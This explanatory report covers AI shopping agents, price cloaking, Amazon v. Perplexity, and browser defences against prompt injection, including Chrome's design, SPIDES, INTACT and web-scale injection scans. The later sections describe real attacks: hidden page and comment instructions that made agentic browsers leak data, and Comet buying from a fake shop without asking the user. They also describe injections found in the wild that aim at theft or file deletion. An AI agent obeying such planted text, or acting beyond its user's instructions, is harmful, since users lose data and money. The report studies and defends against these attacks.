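Rules on identification would also need an exception for inspectors. If every automated visitor had to identify itself, an inspector could no longer use software to pose as a shopper. US anti-hacking law raises a similar problem. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a court brief warning that Amazon's interpretation of that law would discourage public-interest journalism and research.

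Suppose the shop shows a higher price to one agent visit in twenty, chosen at random. One paired visit has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing. The chance that 20 paired visits all find nothing is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so 20 paired visits have about a 64 per cent chance of detecting the higher price at least once.

| Paired visits | Chance of catching the shop at least once |
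|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

If the shop cheated on only one visit in a hundred, the inspector would need 299 paired visits for a 95 per cent chance.

One difference doesn't prove that a shop is cloaking, because its price may change between the two visits. If that happens in one pair of visits in a hundred, an honest shop has a 45 per cent chance of showing at least one difference in 59 pairs. The inspector should also compare pairs of visits by ordinary shoppers, to see how often the page changes by itself, and make more visits whenever a difference appears.

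The calculation also assumes that the shop picks its victims at random. If it cheats only one developer's agents, or only logged-in customers, no number of visits by others will reveal it.

Agents could do some checking themselves. Since the draft lets them choose which requests to sign, an agent could browse jackets without signing and sign only when it places the order. If the price then goes up, the agent can stop and report the shop. The shop might still recognise the agent from its behaviour, and would find it harder to limit any one developer's traffic while agents browse. But the shop would know whose agent was placing an order, which is when it most needs to know.

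### When a site may refuse an agent

If the jacket shop refuses all agents, a customer who relies on one has to shop by hand or go elsewhere, even though the shop would gladly have sold her the jacket. Pattison and colleagues think sites should have to justify such refusals, and they propose three principles.

The first is delegation, meaning that someone who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The agent doesn't need a right of its own, just as a relative doesn't need one to make medical decisions for an incapacitated patient. Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a browser, which a site shouldn't choose for its visitors.

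A site might object that it can already stop customers from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend gets something she might otherwise have paid for, while an agent would not have bought access for itself. This reply is less convincing when applied to the company behind the agent, which may charge for its service or learn what people buy. The principle also would not cover an agent that collected training data for its developer, since that goes beyond what its user delegated.

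The second principle, transparency, would require sites to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and the people who authorised them. If a person could read a page anonymously, an agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it. Web Bot Auth can't show this because it doesn't cover users or delegation. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to one person, since sites could use it to track that person. Pattison and colleagues would instead extend existing login standards to show who authorised an agent.

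The third principle is proportional restriction. A site could restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, supported by actual incidents or safety tests. The restriction would have to work, be no stricter than necessary, and do no more harm than good. The table applies this test to five reasons the jacket shop might give.

| The shop's reason | A milder measure | Could it refuse all agents? |
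|---|---|---|
| Agents request too many pages | Limit how fast each agent can browse | Only if limits don't work |
| Thieves use agents with stolen cards | Ask the customer to confirm payment | Only if confirmation doesn't stop the fraud |
| The shop can't tell whose agent is visiting | Ask for a signature | No, but it might refuse orders from unsigned agents |
| Agents don't look at advertisements | Charge agents a fee that it discloses | Probably not |
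| The shop wants customers to use its own agent | Compete on quality | No |

Pattison and colleagues would also let a site protect third parties' privacy, prevent unlawful purchases and, in exceptional cases, keep a space such as a support group for people only. They doubt that advertising revenue justifies such restrictions, because people may already use ad blockers.

Platforms emphasise cost, security and their terms of service. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. The researchers reply that most of the extra load still comes from scrapers collecting training data, and their principles would let sites block those scrapers. This reply will weaken if people start using agents for most of their browsing.

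Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for protecting them. Amazon also objected that Comet avoided identifying itself and didn't offer to add products to a delivery the customer was already expecting. Customers can decide for themselves whether the delivery option matters. The risk of stolen passwords is a better reason to restrict an agent, because fraud can also cost the shop and the bank money.

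Amazon made similar arguments in September 2026, when it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage.

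Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent is more like a delivery app or a browser. Muse resembles both, since Meta runs it as a service but it shops on the user's instructions.

The size of the site should matter too. Customers can easily avoid a small shop that refuses their agents, and the shop may not have the staff to design milder measures. A large marketplace is harder to avoid and has the resources to design such measures, so a rule could reasonably require more of it.

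### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a federal anti-hacking law) and a similar California law. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon argued that it did so without identifying itself and in breach of Amazon's terms. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to keep out agents because they don't see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

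In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site because Amazon hadn't authorised it, even if Amazon's customers had. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and other organisations supported Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

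The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the case depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Those servers don't contact Amazon's directly, so the court found that the customer had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

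The court also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. It saw only weak and abstract evidence that the assistant might choose a worse product or price. The court was applying the ordinary test for a temporary order, but Pattison and colleagues' requirement that risks be concrete would lead to a similar result.

The ruling does not give agents a general right to enter websites. An agent's visit might count as access by its developer if the agent runs in the developer's data centre and contacts the shop directly, or if the developer has more control over it. This gives developers a legal reason to run agents through their users' computers, where their traffic is harder to distinguish from a person's. The court also left Amazon free to bring other claims, such as breach of its terms of service.

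Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin reports that Amazon was now relying on contract law, and that the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

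Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported the district court's latest decision on 1 December. The judge cut some of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon may still lose those claims. The August ruling depended on how the assistant communicated with Amazon, so the outcome could be different if the assistant works differently on those devices.

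### Network providers as private gatekeepers

Few small shops will check signatures or write rules for each agent themselves. Most would leave this to a network provider such as Cloudflare, which the Web Bot Auth draft allows. The provider can use one copy of a developer's keys for all its customers. A shop with no security staff could then recognise agents as well as a large marketplace does.

The arrangement also gives the provider a lot of power. If its default setting blocks an agent, the agent loses access to many sites at once, even if few of their operators have considered whether to block it. Pattison and colleagues complain that existing laws and practices give cloud security providers almost unlimited discretion to block agents. Blocking is often covert, so a user may think her agent works poorly.

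A provider's technical choices can become rules in practice. According to *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare accepts only one signature algorithm and recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. The draft permits other algorithms and much longer periods. A short expiry time makes stolen signatures less useful, but a developer who followed the draft and chose a different algorithm could fail Cloudflare's check on every site that uses that check.

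Cloudflare has a commercial interest in recognising automated visitors. Its Pay per Crawl service lets sites charge crawlers for access through a broker that handles identity, prices and payment. This may help publishers recover some of the money they lose to AI systems. But a company that runs both the checks and the payments has a reason to want more visitors to need its approval.

An open standard limits this power somewhat. Under the draft, any developer can publish keys and any site can check them without a prior agreement or a central list. Registries would help sites find known agents, but they could restore that power if large providers admitted only the agents on their own lists.

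Default blocking would also give developers good reason not to sign their agents' requests. A provider that blocked every agent it recognised would stop those that signed but, judging by Wang's tests of Cloudflare's bot detection, would miss many of the others.

Providers could make signing more attractive by asking each site operator to choose which agents to admit. When a provider blocks a signed agent, it could tell the agent whether the site or the provider made the decision and why, and give the agent's developer a way to appeal. The agent could then explain to its user why it couldn't buy the jacket, and the shop could find out if its provider was turning away customers it wanted.

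## Limiting in the browser what a misled agent can do

Browser makers can assume that some pages will mislead the agent, and limit what it can then read, send or buy. They don't need a site's help to do this, because the browser runs on the user's side and handles every page the user opens. Its ordinary software can refuse an action no matter what text the page contains. Content markers, by contrast, depend on honest sites, and a dishonest shop can use a signed request to decide which visitors to cheat.

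A researcher quoted by the University of Washington said that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a computer to attack, whereas people can now safely visit almost any site. Much of that progress came from browsers restricting what a site's code can do, but agents get around many of those restrictions.

### Why protections built for scripts don't stop an agent

When a user has her bank open in one tab and the jacket shop in another, the same-origin policy prevents the shop's scripts from reading or changing the bank's page. The policy also covers frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, such as advertisements and payment forms. Many sites add a content security policy, which limits where the browser may load scripts from and so makes it harder for an attacker to run code in their pages.

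Neither policy stops the user from copying her account number from the bank's page into the shop's form. The browser treats this as her own decision. An agent can copy text between sites with the same authority. If it is misled by a review into copying the account number, the browser has nothing to block, because no script has crossed an origin. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker doesn't have.

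Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, describes two more protections that agents undo. Sites remove code from what visitors post, but an injection written in plain English contains no code to remove. Browsers also rely on a person being present. They hold back pop-ups until someone clicks, ask before a site uses the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window. When an agent clicks for the user, the user may never look at the page.

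### What tests of real browsers found

Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed in August 2025 that instructions in a Reddit comment could make Perplexity's Comet browser send out private data from accounts the user was logged into. Iqbal quotes Brave's conclusion that the same-origin policy becomes "effectively useless" once an agent follows such instructions. He also cites an October 2025 report by the security company LayerX, in which a specially written link made Comet leak email and calendar data. *Mind the Web* (2025) reported success rates above 80 per cent for attacks that required only posting content on public websites.

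These results are about a year old or older, and developers have changed their products since then. But the problem affected more than one browser. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, January 2026) described attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. Some attacks spread false information, and others leaked data between sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). They built pages with embedded frames and text boxes, then asked each agent about them. They also asked each agent to do what a page instructed, as a simple stand-in for a prompt injection.

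| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Types text when the user asks | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas, normal mode | no | with permission | with permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no |
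| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |

An attacker needs all three abilities to steal data in this way. The researchers carried out the full theft only on the now withdrawn Atlas, in Agent Mode. They got a page to take text from a frame inside it, and a frame to take text from the page around it. The second is more worrying because the frame could be an advertisement on an honest site.

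Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the first two abilities, and only the model's refusal to obey the page prevented the theft. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had not tried to write a sophisticated injection, so they don't treat these refusals as reliable protection. The products that did best on this test were also the most limited in what they could do. Firefox, for example, sent its agent the text of the page only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page.

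Some attacks don't need an injection. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* looks at web scams originally designed to trick people. It lists 20 attacks, implements 18, and finds that ten older web threats return, often in a stronger form, when an agent does the browsing. Fourteen of the attacks worked across four major models from several companies. Iqbal describes an earlier example in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking the user.

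### One shopping task in Chrome

Google first published its detailed design for limiting Chrome's own agent in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). A shopping task shows how the design's parts fit together. The user again wants a waterproof jacket under £100. The outdoor shop has a suitable jacket for £70 and a very similar one for £95. The user's webmail is open in another tab.

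Chrome first limits which origins the agent can use. A gating function that isn't exposed to untrusted web content selects the sites relevant to the task. The agent can only read origins on one list, but can also click and type on origins on another. When the user wants to buy a jacket, a review site could go on the first list and the shop on the second, while the user's webmail would be on neither. If a customer review contains an instruction to copy the user's latest emails into a form, the agent can't get the emails.

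The design also hides from the model any frame loaded from an unrelated origin, such as one containing an advertisement. An agent could still leak a card number by opening an attacker's web address with the number written into it, so Chrome restricts the addresses the model composes to known public ones.

The early version tracked only the origins where the agent could act, which may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Chrome's agent reading frames from other origins. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) described Chrome as limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but did not distinguish the two lists.

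Even a complete version of Chrome's check would miss some advertisements. Shops often let outside companies run scripts on their pages, and whatever these scripts write into the main page carries the shop's origin, so the check would treat it as the shop's own. Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element on the home pages of 1,270 popular sites. The browser's usual method missed 58.7 per cent of the elements that outside companies had created or changed, and 86 per cent of the pages had at least one such element.

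Chrome also uses a critic like the one Google recommends to other agent developers. The critic receives the user's goal and a description of each proposed action, but not the page's unfiltered text. If the user asked only for a jacket and an injection makes the agent try to add gloves to the basket, the critic can veto that action. The agent then has to make a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

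The critic doesn't read the page, so an attacker can't easily mislead it, but it also has no information about the similar jacket the shop sells for £70. If the agent chooses the £95 one, the critic has no grounds to reject it, because the jacket is waterproof and within the user's budget.

Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm certain steps, such as opening a banking site or signing in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before the agent buys something, sends a message or takes another important action. Berschadski adds that the user can watch a log of the agent's steps, and that Chrome's browsing history marks the background pages an agent visited.

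Confirmation works best when the user can see the mistake. She will probably notice gloves in her basket, but a £95 jacket looks like what she asked for. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also cite research showing that people often miss or ignore security warnings.

Chrome also scans each page for injections, and Google tests the browser against automatically generated attacks. Parker says Google uses the success rates of these attacks to check changes to the design, but neither of Google's two accounts includes the rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each control helps.

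### Tracking where information came from

Limits based on origins can be too loose and too strict at once. Customer reviews share the shop's origin, so an origin limit won't stop a review from getting the agent to post the user's saved address in a public comment there. But an agent comparing jackets has to carry product names from one shop to another, and asking the user for permission each time would be tiresome.

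*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual pieces of information instead. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which makes both a browser and an agent. The user lists the sites whose operators she trusts, and those operators label parts of their pages to show whether they vouch for the content and who may read it. SPIDES ignores labels from every other site and treats everything there as untrusted and public.

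On the shop's page, the agent sees the jacket's name and price, but the agent's software replaces each review with a placeholder. The agent can have a second model, which can't take actions, summarise the reviews, but the software hides the summary from the agent too. If the agent needs to know what the reviews contain, it can have the software reveal them. From then on, the software assumes that untrusted text may have influenced everything the agent does.

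The software keeps a similar record of who may read private information. If the shop and a courier may both read the user's address, but only her webmail site may read her emails, then once an agent has seen the address and the emails, the software takes the intersection of the two sets of permitted readers. Here that leaves only the user, so no site may receive all of the information.

Before each action, the software applies one or both of these tests:

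- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted has influenced the agent's decision or the information it is about to use.
- **Permitted flow:** the receiving site may read all the private information involved.

A click on a trusted site, where the user may have an account, has to pass the trusted-action test. Typing without submitting, or clicking on an untrusted site, has to pass only one of the two tests. An agent that has read only trusted material may therefore send private data anywhere, on the reasoning that no attacker could have prompted it. The user has to approve any action that fails.

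To test this, the researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They used five models and repeated each test five times. For attacks that gave instructions, they simulated the worst case by replacing a model's response with the action the attacker wanted whenever the model read the attacker's text. The success rates therefore measure how well the limits work after an attack has fooled the model, not how often attacks fool it. The table combines the paper's separate results for different kinds of task and attack.

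| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Attacks that succeeded with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 95% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 72% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 58% | 0% |

SPIDES reduced the share of tasks completed by 5 to 11 percentage points on three models. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES, partly because it hid passwords and phishing messages that often caused the provider's safety filters to stop the undefended agent. SOPGuard, a defence that checked only transfers between origins, let through 53 to 73 per cent of attacks, depending on the model.

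In one attack, a private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into her public profile. SOPGuard allowed this in all 25 runs because the data never left the site. SPIDES stopped it every time, since the agent couldn't save the profile after reading the message.

SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and roughly doubled the estimated cost of running the models. Once an agent has revealed a review, every later click on a trusted site needs approval, because the software never stops treating the agent as possibly misled. The zero in the table depends on a simulated user who always recognised unsafe requests, and real users will approve some of them.

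SPIDES also depends on accurate labels, so the browser maker can't act entirely alone. Zverev and colleagues argue that labelling is no more of a burden than providing accessibility information, which is already common. But many commercial sites provide that information badly, and a labelling mistake can expose private data. If a user puts a dishonest shop on her trusted list, the shop can also vouch for its own manipulative text.

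### Keeping one part of a page from influencing another

Iqbal's system, INTACT, works out what each element on a page can do and which company's script created or changed it. He doesn't want to depend on labels from sites, because sites have been slow to adopt even established protections such as content security policy. A site operator also can't label everything, because outside scripts keep changing the page.

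INTACT then shows the model one element at a time. For each element, the model decides whether the user's task needs it and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select something. The model also gets a short list of its earlier actions, but not the text of any other element. A paragraph that tells the agent to buy the £95 jacket can't lead to a click on that jacket's button, because the model is shown the paragraph and the button separately. The software would also reject a click on the paragraph itself, because it has nothing to click.

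An attacker can still add a tempting button to the page. If an outside company created the button, INTACT asks the user before clicking it.

Iqbal planted one attack on each of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey injected instructions. A conventional agent that read the whole page planned to follow the attack on 73.1 per cent of the pages. With INTACT this fell to 12.8 per cent, and in each of these cases the user would at most have seen a request to permit the harmful step. Most of these requests came from attackers' own buttons and forms. In the 546 attacks that tried to make the agent type data from the page into the attacker's form, the conventional agent copied the data 345 times and INTACT never did.

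INTACT would not have asked for permission on 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. About half of the rest involved cookie notices and similar consent forms run by outside companies.

INTACT was much slower, though. It typically took 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional agent. Iqbal estimates that running more of the work in parallel would reduce INTACT's time to about 12.5 seconds. A language model judged the conventional agent's plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable on 3.7 per cent of tasks. The model judged only the elements each plan had selected, and neither agent carried out its plan.

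The loss could be larger for shopping. Iqbal acknowledges that INTACT can't compare values across elements, because the model never sees two of them together. Such an agent is safe from many injections, but it can't compare the £70 and £95 prices, so it can't do much of what a shopper wants. Developers could add ordinary software to collect and compare prices, but judging which jackets are similar would still require reading their descriptions together.

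### The overpriced jacket

The table shows how the three designs would probably handle five problems in the jacket task. These are inferences from the designs, not test results.

| Problem | Chrome's design | SPIDES | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review tells the agent to copy the user's emails | Blocks access to the webmail | Hides the review, or asks the user before a risky step | The review can't direct an action elsewhere |
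| Review tells the agent to post the user's address on the shop's site | The critic may veto it | Asks before the agent submits the post | The review can't direct an action elsewhere |
| Advertisement tells the agent to add gloves | Hides an unrelated frame, and the critic may veto the gloves | Hides the advertisement if it is labelled untrusted | The advertisement can't direct an action elsewhere |
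| False review recommends the £95 jacket | Probably allows it if the user confirms the purchase | Hides the review, or asks before the agent buys | The review can't affect the decision about the jacket |
| Shop's own description wrongly makes the £95 jacket sound better | Probably allows it if the user confirms the purchase | Allows it if the user trusts the shop | Allows it, because the design assumes an honest shop |

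The controls are strongest against actions that clearly fall outside the task, such as reading emails or buying gloves. They are weaker against the purchase of the £95 jacket, because it fits the user's request, comes from a relevant site and is within her limit. The shop can lead the agent to this purchase with slanted text alone or by showing agents a higher price. The user loses £25 and has no particular reason to suspect it.

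Her £100 limit still caps the loss on this purchase. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss but might rule out the best jacket, and a manipulative shop can price its product just below whatever limit it expects.

The browser's confirmation screen could be more helpful if it showed the chosen jacket alongside the other jackets on the pages the agent visited, with their prices. The browser's ordinary software would have to collect this list, since a misled model might leave out the £70 jacket. The user could then compare the jackets, although the list wouldn't include a cheaper jacket on a site the agent never opened or a lower price that the shop showed only to people.

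### Browser makers as rule-setters

The few companies that make the browsers most people use can change the rules quickly. Parker notes that Chrome's automatic updates deliver fixes to users very quickly. When Google tightens an origin limit, millions of users can benefit without any shop changing its page. By contrast, a content marker does little until many sites have added it correctly.

Browser makers can also influence agents that other companies build. Claude for Chrome is an extension, a program that users add to the browser, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that it could run code inside pages and frames from any origin they tried. Google recommends origin limits for such agents too, in its security guidance. This is only advice, but Google warns on Chrome for Developers that the rules of its extension store may change as agents develop. It could then require such limits for any agent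 in the store.

The same power could help Google against competitors. Google supplies its own agent, Gemini, so a strict rule for extensions could protect users but also make Gemini more convenient than Claude. The gating function decides which origins are relevant to a task, so whoever controls it also influences which shops can sell a user a jacket. Google also sells search advertising, and its customers might want the agent to see their advertisements, although the published design would hide many of them. Nothing in these sources shows that Google has used the controls to favour itself, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it did. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant.

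Commercial pressure can also weaken the rules. An agent that asks for two approvals per purchase will seem clumsier than one that asks for none, and users can notice this more easily than the difference in safety. Companies disagree about when a weakness deserves attention. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to all the vendors. Brave, Google and Microsoft gave thoughtful replies, while OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out.

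Browser makers would be more trustworthy rule-setters if they applied the same limits to their own agents as to extensions, explained how they decide which sites are relevant, and published results on a shared test. The open test collections from SPIDES and INTACT could be a starting point. A shared test should count completed tasks and requests for approval as well as blocked attacks, since a browser could block every attack by refusing to do anything. It should also cover overpriced choices, which neither collection was mainly designed to measure.

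Many agents would remain outside these rules. Some fetch a page's text directly without opening a browser, and the research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested worked largely from search snippets. Others, such as Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside with automation software. Chrome's critic and origin lists protect Chrome's own agent, so an outside agent would need its own versions.

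Developers of outside agents could build these controls. INTACT runs on an unmodified copy of Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Chrome, and SPIDES works through a modified version of Playwright, a common automation tool. But a developer who wants a faster or cheaper agent can leave such controls out, and a browser maker has little power over an agent that doesn't use the maker's browser or extension store.

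## Finding manipulative pages and penalising them

The controls in one company's browser don't protect people whose agents work outside it. Penalising the jacket shop could protect those people too, because it would give the shop a reason to remove the manipulative content from the page that every agent reads. But someone first has to find that page among billions of others and be sure enough of what it contains to punish its owner.

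### What scans of the web have found

In April 2026, Google reported searching for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive made up mostly of static pages from the English-speaking web. Software first picked out pages with phrases common in injections. Gemini then classified the intent of the suspicious text and checked whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

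Most of what Google found fell into six categories. It calls only the last two malicious.

| Category | What Google found |
|---|---|
| Harmless pranks | Hidden text telling assistants to change their tone |
| Helpful guidance | Requests to add context to a summary |
| Search optimisation | Text promoting one business over others, some of it apparently written by an automated tool |
| Deterring agents | Requests not to crawl the site, and a trap page that never finishes loading |
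| Data theft | A small number of attempts, including a site author's experiment |
| Destruction | Commands to delete the files on a user's machine |

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. A single site can also shift the total by putting the same text on every page. Khodayari and colleagues found the same wording on 1,463 pages across only two host names.

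Most of the malicious text was crude. Google mainly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and it found little sign of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. It doubted that the commands to delete files would work. It still expects more and better attacks, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

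The scan left out most social media, since Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers. Google plans a separate study of social media. A search for known phrases also misses unusual wording and slanted text, and a site that cloaks its pages could show Common Crawl a clean version.

Khodayari and colleagues published a count, which Google had not done. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or about eight pages in a million. They consider this a lower bound because their search missed text in pictures, text in most languages and cloaked pages. Where the Internet Archive had a copy of the page from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent of the copies already contained an injection.

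Security companies have mostly collected individual cases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live sites that the security company Forcepoint found through its own monitoring. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases and an earlier scam advertisement for "military glasses". The advertisement's page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled a working ad checker.

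| Source | What it searched | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 9,676 pages with injections | A count, probably too low |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | 32 per cent rise in malicious cases | A trend without a count |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | 13 described cases, and the share of each type | Collected cases, with shares of an unpublished total |
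| Sewani | Forcepoint's monitoring data | 10 described cases | Collected cases |

The two companies' cases can't be added together, because both lists include a site that asks agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Of the injections Unit 42 detected, 14.2 per cent aimed to destroy data, but its percentages don't show how common attacks are across the web.

Unit 42 and Sewani both write that attackers are actively weaponising the technique, which sounds more alarming than Google's account. But all three found text with harmful aims on live sites, and none documents a user who lost money or data because of it. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks also sell protection against such attacks.

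### Why most flagged pages would be innocent

Malicious pages are so rare that even an accurate filter will mostly flag clean ones. Suppose a search engine scans 2.5 billion pages and one in a million, or 2,500 in total, is malicious. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the malicious pages and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the clean ones would flag 2,250 malicious pages and about 250,000 clean ones. If the search engine penalised every flagged page, it would penalise about 111 clean pages for each malicious one.

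A second stage of review changes this considerably. Suppose a language model reads every flagged page, keeps the flag on 95 per cent of the malicious ones and removes it from 99 per cent of the clean ones. People then check the pages that are still flagged, keeping the flag on 98 per cent of the malicious ones and again removing it from 99 per cent of the clean ones.

| Stage | Malicious pages remaining | Clean pages remaining | Malicious share |
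|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 2,500 | about 2.5 billion | 0.0001% |
| After the filter | 2,250 | 250,000 | 0.9% |
| After the model | 2,138 | 2,500 | 46% |
| After human review | 2,095 | 25 | 99% |

The model also makes human review practical. At five minutes a page, people would need about 21,000 hours to check everything the filter flagged, but under 400 hours, or about ten weeks' work for one person, to check only the pages the model passes on. However, every stage misses some manipulative pages, and in total 405 of the original 2,500 are missed.

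These figures assume, perhaps optimistically, that the model is good at recognising the filter's mistakes. Unit 42's article about injections, for example, opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, so a filter that looks for instructions to AI readers might flag the article for its safety warning. If the model misjudged such pages so often that it cleared only 90 per cent of clean pages, 25,000 would remain and the malicious share would fall to 8 per cent.

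Attackers can also write text aimed at the reviewing model, as the seller of military glasses did, so that model needs the same protection as any other agent.

Khodayari and colleagues' results show how much the share of relevant pages depends on what the inspector is looking for. They confirmed 43 per cent of their matches in Common Crawl as real injections, a much better rate than the invented filter's. However, they accepted every match in an HTTP header as genuine, and only about 30 per cent of the other matches were real. Most real injections had nothing to do with selling. After the researchers added two more data sources, they had 22,423 flagged pages, of which 1,257 tried to manipulate reputations. An inspector looking for shops like the one selling the jacket would have found about one in 18 flagged pages relevant.

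Inspectors can save work because site owners copy one another. Just 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections, so an inspector could judge a template once and apply the decision to thousands of pages. This will help less once site owners know which wording brings a penalty.

### What Google and Bing forbid

Google's spam policies apply to every site that wants to appear in its search results. An older version defined spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate Google's systems in order to rank highly. On 15 May 2026 Google widened the definition to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". These responses include AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

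PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes Google's policy update as a clarification that introduced no new rules. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says it already enforced the rules. A BBC investigation had found that misleading pages could influence AI Overviews and chatbots.

The policies cover several of the jacket shop's possible tricks, but each rule has a gap.

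| What the shop does | Google's rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an order to recommend the jacket in white text | Forbids hidden text meant solely to manipulate search engines | The shop may have written it for another company's agent |
| Shows agents a different page | Forbids misleading differences between what users and search engines see | People and Google's crawler may both get the clean page |
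| Leaves an injection in a customer review | Treats spam posted by visitors as a violation | The shop may not know about it |
| Describes the jacket in slanted language | Forbids manipulating AI responses | Google doesn't define where persuasion becomes manipulation |

The hidden-text rule avoids one problem with a strict same-content rule, because it exempts text that helps people who use screen readers. It also exempts tabs and other ordinary design features that show text only when a visitor asks for it.

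A few weeks after the clarification, Google released a spam update, which is a change to how its systems enforce these policies. It rolled out worldwide from 24 to 26 June. Truelogic's report had linked Google's stricter treatment of AI manipulation to June, but there is no good evidence that the update targeted it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026), Google said only that this was "a normal spam update". The article's author thought it felt more widespread than usual, but that isn't evidence of what kind of spam it caught. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) records another update, from 18 to 21 August.

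Bing's rule is older and more specific. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes the original version, which Microsoft introduced in 2024. It forbids site owners from adding content that attempts prompt injection on language models that Bing uses. The penalty is "demotion or even delisting".

Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that the brief rule became a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, and that the section also covers Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The rule against keyword stuffing now extends to content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. Triggering citations is the purpose of generative engine optimisation, so an honest marketer may struggle to tell how much of it the rule allows.

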